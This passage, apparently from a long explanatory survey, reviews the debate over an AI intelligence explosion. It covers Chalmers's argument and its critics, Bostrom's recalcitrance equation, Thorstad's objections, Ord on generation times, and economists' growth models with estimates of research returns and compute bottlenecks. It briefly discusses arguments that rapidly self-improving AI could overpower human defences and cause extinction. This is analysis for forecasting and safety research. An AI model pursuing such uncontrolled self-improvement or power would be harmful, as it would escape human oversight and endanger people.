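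One of those three, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, argued from the theory of computation, which sorts machines by which problems they can solve, however long they take. All ordinary computers belong to one class, and computation alone cannot move a machine from that class to a higher one. Bringsjord concluded that ordinary AI could never create AI++, so the argument must have a false premise. He also placed humans in the higher class, which would mean ordinary AI could not even reach the human level. Chalmers replied that a machine's class does not determine its intelligence. If humans are in the ordinary class, mice and Einstein are both in it, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top. If humans are in the higher class, nature contains processes that ordinary computers lack, and engineers could try to build machines that use them.

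Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that returns may diminish. He argued that if each machine improves on the last by an ever smaller amount, the series approaches a limit, and that no method of improvement works without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, and that it uses extendible methods only for the short step from AI to AI+. After that, he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods. This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, but it doesn't show that steps of a fixed size will remain possible, which McDermott doubted.

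The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought that a catastrophe would probably happen before we reached a singularity. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many simulated worlds, most minds like ours are inside one. Prinz inferred that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened and we are among its simulations. Our makers would then probably destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would run most simulations unobserved, as scientists leave a program running overnight, and might well have ways of stopping anything from escaping. Prinz added that disease, weapons or environmental damage might destroy us anyway. Chalmers accepted this, because his conclusion allows for defeaters such as catastrophes. But the likelier such catastrophes are, the less his conclusion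 tells us about what will actually happen.

Hanson, by contrast, accepted all three premises but complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Civilisation already becomes more capable through culture and economic growth, and average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade. He argued that these trends would lead to AI++ even without machines designing machines. Chalmers replied that the trends are too slow. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing like the gap between a human and a mouse. He also said that Hanson had given no argument for a large speed-up. Hanson did point to earlier speed-ups, since growth became much faster with farming and again with industry, but two past jumps are weak evidence for a third. The two were partly measuring different things, as Hanson counted what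 a whole civilisation can do, while Chalmers was mostly concerned with the abilities of individual systems.

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter sided with proponents of the singularity, but he questioned what it would mean for intelligence to explode. His paper *Can Intelligence Explode?* distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. If the computers running a simulated society of minds became a thousand times faster, the minds would do a thousand times as much thinking in a day, but none of them would think any better. Their clocks would speed up too, so they might not notice the change. According to Awret, Hutter thought that outsiders might miss it as well, because information compressed as far as possible looks like random noise.

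Chalmers agreed that people inside might not detect a perfectly even speed-up, but he expected some processes to remain slow, which they could use for comparison. He also expected outsiders either to notice effects or to die suddenly. He partly conceded the main point, saying that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would seem to be on another level, even if each of its thoughts was ordinary. If such a being counts as nearly superintelligent, the case for something close to AI++ no longer depends on the proportionality thesis alone.

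A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised an objection that Chalmers found especially interesting. Suppose people could train a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this, yet the argument copies Good's almost word for word. Chalmers answered that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can achieve. AI designers can at least change the "brain" they work with. But the parody shows that Good's argument needs the proportionality thesis as an extra assumption, which has to be true of machines even though it is probably false of teachers.

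Chalmers considered that thesis the most important assumption and was disappointed that none of the symposium's 26 articles concentrated on it. According to Awret, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander did suggest that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design, but Chalmers's reply to him addressed other points.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom gave a more quantitative account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a wide public. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out its central equation before criticising it:

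rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort going into improving the system, adjusted for its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit. The equation gives very different results depending on how these two quantities change as the system improves. Here *I* stands for intelligence and *k* for a constant.

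| Who supplies the effort | Effort needed for one more unit | Rate of change of *I* | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant level | Constant | *k* | In a straight line |
| The machine, in proportion to *I* | Rises in proportion to *I* | *k* | In a straight line |
| The machine, in proportion to *I* | Rises as the square root of *I* | *k*√*I* | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
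| The machine, in proportion to *I* | Constant | *kI* | Exponential |
| The machine, in proportion to *I* | Falls as 1/*I* | *kI*² | Reaches infinity on a finite date |

In the exponential case, intelligence grows from *I*₀ to *I*₀e^(*kt*) in time *t*, so each doubling takes the same time. Such growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

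In the last case, each gain makes the machine better at design and makes the next gain easier. The solution is *I* = *I*₀ ÷ (1 − *kI*₀*t*), and the denominator reaches zero when *t* = 1 ÷ (*kI*₀). If that date is four years away, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the one after that six months. These are the same intervals as in Yudkowsky's speed explosion.

In Bostrom's example, people at first apply a roughly constant effort, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. Since growth is proportional to *I* while effort is constant, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. Then the machine begins to add its own effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If time is measured from the moment when the machine's contribution equals the people's, and *I* is set to 1 at that moment, intelligence grows at a rate of *cI*(1 + *I*), where *c* is the natural logarithm of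 2 divided by 18 months. Intelligence then doubles in about seven and a half months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad gives these figures for Bostrom's model.

The philosopher Toby Ord has since questioned whether such models should produce infinities so easily. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he notes that modellers usually assume the rate of change is some power of current ability. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. But if the rate is, for example, ability multiplied by its logarithm, ability grows faster than any exponential and still stays finite at every date.

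Ord also argues that modellers have neglected the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If each new system takes a year to build and test, ability is still finite after any number of years, even if the first system is ten times better than its predecessor, the next a hundred times and the next a thousand. Ability can reach infinity on a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and real systems take some time to train and test. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to actually become infinite. The curve might still describe progress well over a large range of abilities before something interrupts it.

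### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, published the most detailed philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines will reach the human level soon. Earlier critics often denied one or the other. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible.

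He points out that rapid growth often slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the United Nations forecast he cites shows the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

The first of his five reasons is that extraordinary claims, by which he means claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. This affects how confident people should be, but gives no reason to expect growth to slow or stop. How improbable the claim seems at the start also depends on what it is compared with. Sustained acceleration is very unusual among technologies, but it would seem less strange to someone who, like Hanson, thinks economic growth has sped up repeatedly over human history.

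Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and cites economists' evidence from medicine, farming and computer chips. He argues that using AI researchers does not remove the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

This shows that each step takes more work, but not that it takes more time. Suppose an AI's first doubling in ability takes a year, and each later doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before. If the AI does the research and its research output doubles with its ability, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. Progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 12, 18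 and 27 months, and progress slows but doesn't stop. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already include diminishing research productivity. The dispute is about whether difficulty rises faster than research output, which his fishing example can't settle.

His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast as before. In AI research, the slow part might be building chip factories or generating electricity. Such a bottleneck limits the speed of progress, which would end the acceleration and so refute the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, and the limit would rise if someone found a way to speed up the slow part.

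The argument from physical limits is different because it does imply that growth must eventually stop. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes chips harder to cool. But the argument doesn't establish where the limit lies. Chalmers had already granted that physics sets limits, and argued that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring humans close to them. A machine could reach a physical limit and still be far more intelligent than any person. Population will level off at about seven times its 1900 level, but we can't infer from that how far above human level machine intelligence might level off.

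Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

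If that pattern holds, progress would slow severely, though again not stop, since more computing power would still bring further gains. But the pattern depends partly on the choice of scale. The Elo rating used in chess and Go is logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers noticed the same difficulty in his own argument, and it affects both sides. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure on which intelligence has grown exponentially, and then to explain why growth on that measure should give a machine great powers. That seems a fair demand, because the odds of winning at chess do not obviously measure anything that would help a machine design its successor.

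### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single observation, a comparison between Turing and an average person. The comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so critics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall later. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

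These objections are strong enough that the Turing example should count for very little as evidence, but they weaken the thesis itself less. Thorstad says that one observation cannot show that high returns continue indefinitely, but Chalmers needs them to continue only until machines reach superintelligence, which takes 49 generations in the example above. Nobody has shown whether returns stay high for that long.

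Thorstad examines each of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe improvements that may well happen. Engineers could quickly simplify the first simulated brain, train a system on a whole library, or give a system more hardware. Thorstad finds no explanation of why any of these improvements would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. Two more reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might suddenly become able to apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad thinks these only restate the hope that an explosion will occur.

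Thorstad also disputes the history behind Bostrom's equation. Bostrom assumed that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that recalcitrance was falling. But Thorstad cites an estimate that each doubling of chip capacity took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

That conclusion holds for the effort needed for each *doubling*, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each *unit*. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose eighteenfold. The effort needed for each unit of capacity therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If that trend continued and machines supplied effort in proportion to their capacity, capacity in the equation would still reach infinity on a finite date.

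Thorstad's other historical point, that chip capacity is not intelligence, weakens Bostrom's case more. If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence did rise about eighteenfold, and the equation gives growth that eventually slows. Thorstad's objection to Bostrom therefore depends on his fifth reason and on whether a straight line correctly describes the growth of machine intelligence.

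### Replies and newer arguments

The main published response to these criticisms is *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. It also defends the strong version with a mathematical model and evidence about machine learning. As Davidson and his co-author describe it, the hypothesis is that a period of rapid technological progress begins once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This is a much more modest claim than the one Thorstad attacks, and Thorstad himself says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly holds that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly and quickly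 change what AI systems can do, in ways that matter for safety.

The remaining disagreement is largely about how much danger a weaker explosion would bring. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. Thorstad objects that it depends on a machine becoming overwhelmingly powerful before anyone can respond. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and people time to learn what the machines do. If the machines are less powerful, proponents have to explain how such machines could destroy humanity, which he thinks even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fail to do. Davidson and his co-author need to explain how merely rapid progress could still outpace those defences. A growth equation cannot settle the disagreement, because the danger also depends on how quickly governments and companies respond.

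When the co-author posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader challenged its assumption that twice as many AI researchers would do roughly twice as much research. The reader objected that copies of one system are identical, whereas human colleagues bring different ideas and training. The co-author asked people to imagine a machine that could duplicate a talented engineer called Ava. Her copies could learn new subjects and come up with new ideas, while a company that hired more people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would help, but thought that a whole company of Avas would share all her blind spots. This objection is serious for large numbers of copies, although developers might reduce the problem by training systems differently.

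Some recent sceptics point to the behaviour of actual AI systems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states that no system has ever kept improving itself without human help, and that experiments aimed at this produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. This counts against the view that existing systems would take off if left alone. It is weaker evidence about the future, because people controlled the important steps in those systems, and the argument for an explosion concerns what happens once machines can take over those steps. Experiments on a single system would also miss a self-improvement loop that runs through a whole company.

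Evidence of success would need the same caution. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply lasting acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. This applies Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example to modern experiments.

Another objection is that a machine may be unable to tell whether it has improved. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system that generates endless changes to itself is only searching, and that recursive self-improvement also requires a reliable test of which changes make the system more capable. The proportionality thesis assumes such a test, since a designer that cannot tell a better successor from a worse one gains little from being cleverer.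 According to the paper, a system would disprove this argument if it learned only from patterns in data, had no independent check on its results, and still kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify across changing fields.

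## How economists and growth modellers study the feedback loop

Whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it is a question about growth rates, which economists already had methods for studying. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find came from their work. In the 2010s a few economists began to apply the same methods to AI.

The economist William Nordhaus, best known for his work on climate change, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in national statistics. He reasoned that if computers were taking over production, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be rising. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Such tests could easily miss a feedback loop that began inside a few AI companies, because those companies make up a small part of the economy.

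In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts among the foundations of the subject. They modelled production and research as collections of tasks, with machines taking over more of them over time. As in Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks, the tasks that machines cannot do come to limit the pace of growth, so explosive growth is most plausible when machines can do every task. Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to separate fields, from cancer drugs to software design, and finds that AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

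### The growth equation

A feedback loop is nothing unusual in technology. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and no explosion followed. What matters is the strength of the loop. Most modellers measure it with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe whole economies. Applied to AI, it reads:

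growth rate of software = *k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is the level of software, usually measured as efficiency. *S* doubles if a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computing power. *R* is research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of *S* slows progress by about 29% unless research effort rises.

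If people do all the research and their number stays the same, each doubling of software therefore takes about 41% longer than the last. If AI systems do the research instead, on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in step with *S*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Modellers usually write this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1.

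If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 15 times the first doubling time, at which point software in the model becomes infinite. If λ is 0.4 and β is unchanged, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

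| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |
| Twenty-first doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Time for the first 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | 11 years | 42 years |
| Time until the model reaches infinity | 15 years | Never |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few years. Progress can be fast even with a value below 1. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort a thousandfold, with λ = 0.4, progress would immediately become about 16 times as fast. It would then slow down, but software would have to double 40 times before progress returned to its original pace. If the equation held for that long, software would improve about a trillionfold even in this "fizzle" case.

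### The case that software alone could explode

Nobody can measure λ and β separately with much confidence, but their ratio, *r*, is easier to estimate. When software improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made two of the earlier estimates for Forethought. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published theirs with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

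| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

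Four of the five central values exceed 1, but four of the six ranges include values below it.

Davidson and his colleagues built simulations on this evidence. The one that Forethought published in 2025 starts once AI has fully automated AI research. It holds computing power constant and lets the supply of AI thinking grow in proportion to the level of software, which includes algorithms, training data and the programs that surround a model. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power. With computing power held constant, software would therefore have to improve twice as fast just to keep overall AI progress at its recent pace.

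The loop could also extend to the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two kinds of reinforcement to the basic model. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. However, the six-year figure assumes fully automated software research, which no company has achieved. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which machines also take over production, so that machines can build more machines.

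William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their claim does not require *r* to exceed 1. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into one decade, with the Manhattan Project beginning three months before the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours.

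Their argument starts with the growth of research effort. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers the world could run therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of the yearly percentage increases. Measured in doublings per year, it is growing about 80 times faster.

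They expect AI research effort to match the human total within two decades. In their cautious scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs by then, and no self-sustaining software feedback loop begins. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. Using a growth equation that accounts for duplicated work and ideas getting harder to find, they calculate that a century of progress in ten years requires about a 600-fold increase in research effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the increase in the cautious scenario is still about a thousand times larger.

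That allowance is the weakest step, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could design far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. They also argue that fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could raise the average across fields even if medicine stood still. But a decade with a century's advances in mathematics and none in medicine would be very unlike the history they imagine compressing. And if research needs experiments in fixed proportion to ideas, more thinking cannot replace them.

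### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and automating the researchers does not create more chips. Economists describe this problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between thinking and computing power is above 1, more thinking can make up for fixed computing power. If it is below 1, fixed computing power caps the pace of research.

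The ceiling depends on the elasticity. Other writers at Epoch AI used a value of about 0.7, which economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If thinking and computing power matter equally today, then at that value even unlimited thinking would make AI research only five or six times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.83, the limit would be about 30 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each possibility means for an explosion:

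- If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, that *r* must exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, thinking still helps but counts for less. When computing power accounts for two-thirds of the research input, for example, *r* must exceed 3.
- If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

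They then tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power can replace researchers. This version of the calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

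The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. As those models grow, each useful experiment needs more computing power, so a company can have far more computing power without being able to run more of these experiments. With experiments rather than raw computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking and experiments are useful only in fixed proportion.

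Neither result deserves much trust. Both come from the same 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every company. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first uses better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

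Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply, because they come from modest changes in labour and equipment, whereas an explosion would multiply the supply of thinking by thousands or millions. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which leaves room for fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on those experiments, he argues, it should have slowed over the past decade. A reader replied that each company might still have run as many of them as before, because companies had increased their spending so much.

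Another reader imagined a company with all of OpenAI's chips, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and are no better than OpenAI's median technical employee. Such a company, the reader argued, would surely make much slower progress. If slower thinking would reduce progress that much, it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the human level. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the experiment-based version of the bottleneck, but he accepted that a bottleneck could appear after software had improved by a few factors of ten. He estimated a 10–40% chance of at least a 100,000-fold software gain in under a year without more chips.

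Computing power might limit the loop in another way, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would not help until companies had more chips to train on. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped.

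### The argument for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think the whole dispute, including their own estimates, rests on weaker evidence than most participants realise. They measured research effort on language models by counting published papers in that field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. When they instead used one company's staff and computing power, they missed what the company learned from universities. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

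They also doubt the equation, which Charles Jones wrote for economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Modellers now apply it to increases of many factors of ten. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. It also treats better software as a way to run more AI researchers, while most people who talk about an intelligence explosion mean smarter ones. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, for example, a 2019 language model that wrote barely coherent text, would change very little.

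Their estimates look much less explosive when they allow for computing power. They guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. If the elasticity is 1, that cuts the effective returns to a third of their previous value, and all their central values fall below 1.

They conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they discover. Other experiments could test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones, or how much of the progress credited to algorithms really comes from better data. They concede that the most informative tests require a full-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford. As a cheap substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster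 they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

Even with plenty of chips, some work has to happen in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work.

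The parameter λ gives every doubling of researchers the same proportional benefit, however many there already are, so it cannot represent a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Trammell adds such a limit, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If it rises more slowly than technology in general, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and noting when extra agents stop helping.

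Ord's work on generation time addresses the same neglect of time. If ability improved continuously, only a very narrow range of equations would give growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this exception would then matter very little.

But AI systems improve in steps. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its ability. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. Ability grows far faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would become infinite by the end of the first generation. So Ord's narrow exception becomes the normal case when steps have a fixed length.

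Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for ability to become infinite on a finite date. Ability must grow without limit over successive generations, and the lengths of those generations must add up to a finite total. The halving intervals of Yudkowsky's speed explosion meet the second condition. Generations lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on do not, because their total grows forever. If the second condition holds, adding a fixed amount of ability each generation is enough, so the result depends on how quickly the generations shorten and hardly at all on the size of the improvements.

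He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the program that directs its own work, but these can improve only a small part of the process. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that, in an explosion, growth would climb from its human-driven rate to a much higher machine-driven one, continue exponentially at that rate for a time, and then level off as ability approached some limit.

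How much this changes depends on when AI development reaches the shortest generation time. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2, doubling times shrink to three months only after software has improved a millionfold. If AI systems could by then design and train a successor in less than three months, the standard equation would describe that whole rise fairly well. Ord's result rules out the curve reaching infinity, but most of the danger lies in the growth before that point.

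Whether growth would become infinite depends on the entire future of the curve, so no measurement over a limited period can prove it or rule it out. Ord still treats strong measured returns as some evidence, and suggests that governments require frontier labs to report their generation times. Some measures of ability could become infinite without any great leap in intelligence. For example, if an AI system stopped making mistakes on one type of task, the average time between its mistakes on that task would be infinite, though it might still be poor at other things.

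*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how fast a loop can amplify itself. It adds that companies that share improvements can together sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. This favours Hanson's picture of a distributed takeoff over Yudkowsky's local one, provided companies do share their improvements.

### Which quantities divide the authors

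Most of these authors accept the same basic mathematics. They disagree mainly about a handful of quantities, few of which anyone has measured well.

| Quantity | What depends on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | Whether *r* exceeds 1 | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
| Growth of research effort | Whether *r* exceeds 1 | Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, but not all of them do research |
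| How easily thinking replaces computing power | Whether a fixed stock of chips stops the loop | Two contradictory estimates from one small set of data |
| How much better AI adds to research effort | Whether the loop can sustain itself yet | Mostly workers' estimates of their own productivity |
| How much better software adds to AI ability | The same | Fairly good, if algorithms help equally at every scale |
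| How much research can happen at once | Whether an explosion comes late or not at all | Hardly any |
| Shortest possible generation time | How long growth can keep accelerating | No systematic record |

Two recent papers combine some of these quantities into an overall answer. Tadepalli objects that the standard equation lets quantity replace quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's alternative model requires AI to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI will take over those tasks from the length of task it can complete, and calculates that each doubling of that length hands over about 60% of the research work still left to people. The 60% figure depends on an assumption about how many long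 tasks research contains.

Each condition requires a value above 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments and train models, so it cannot settle the dispute about that bottleneck. It is more useful for showing that the growth rate of efficiency is the most important input to measure. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest, but it occurs in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, almost twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

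Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI has to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. With their preferred figures, each extra point must raise research productivity by 15% to sustain the loop. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports that AI had made them four times as productive, a figure they think is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but was getting stronger.

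They also warn that a feedback loop could make AI much better at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, without making it equally good at other work. Such a narrow software explosion might have little effect on the wider economy for some time.

The 15% threshold is sensitive to how fast software efficiency improves, which is also the growth rate that matters most in Tadepalli's model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all kinds of software progress are included. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% gain would already be enough. The threshold rises to about 42% with the lowest estimate they cite, 1.5-fold a year. Companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power they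 use to train each model, but they have released little of this data since 2024.

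## How computer scientists moved from dismissal to division

Most of the quantities economists disagree about are facts about AI research, which AI researchers are best placed to know. But for decades, few AI researchers wanted to discuss an intelligence explosion. Their main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the question in 2008 and found little to worry about.

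### The panel of 2008–09

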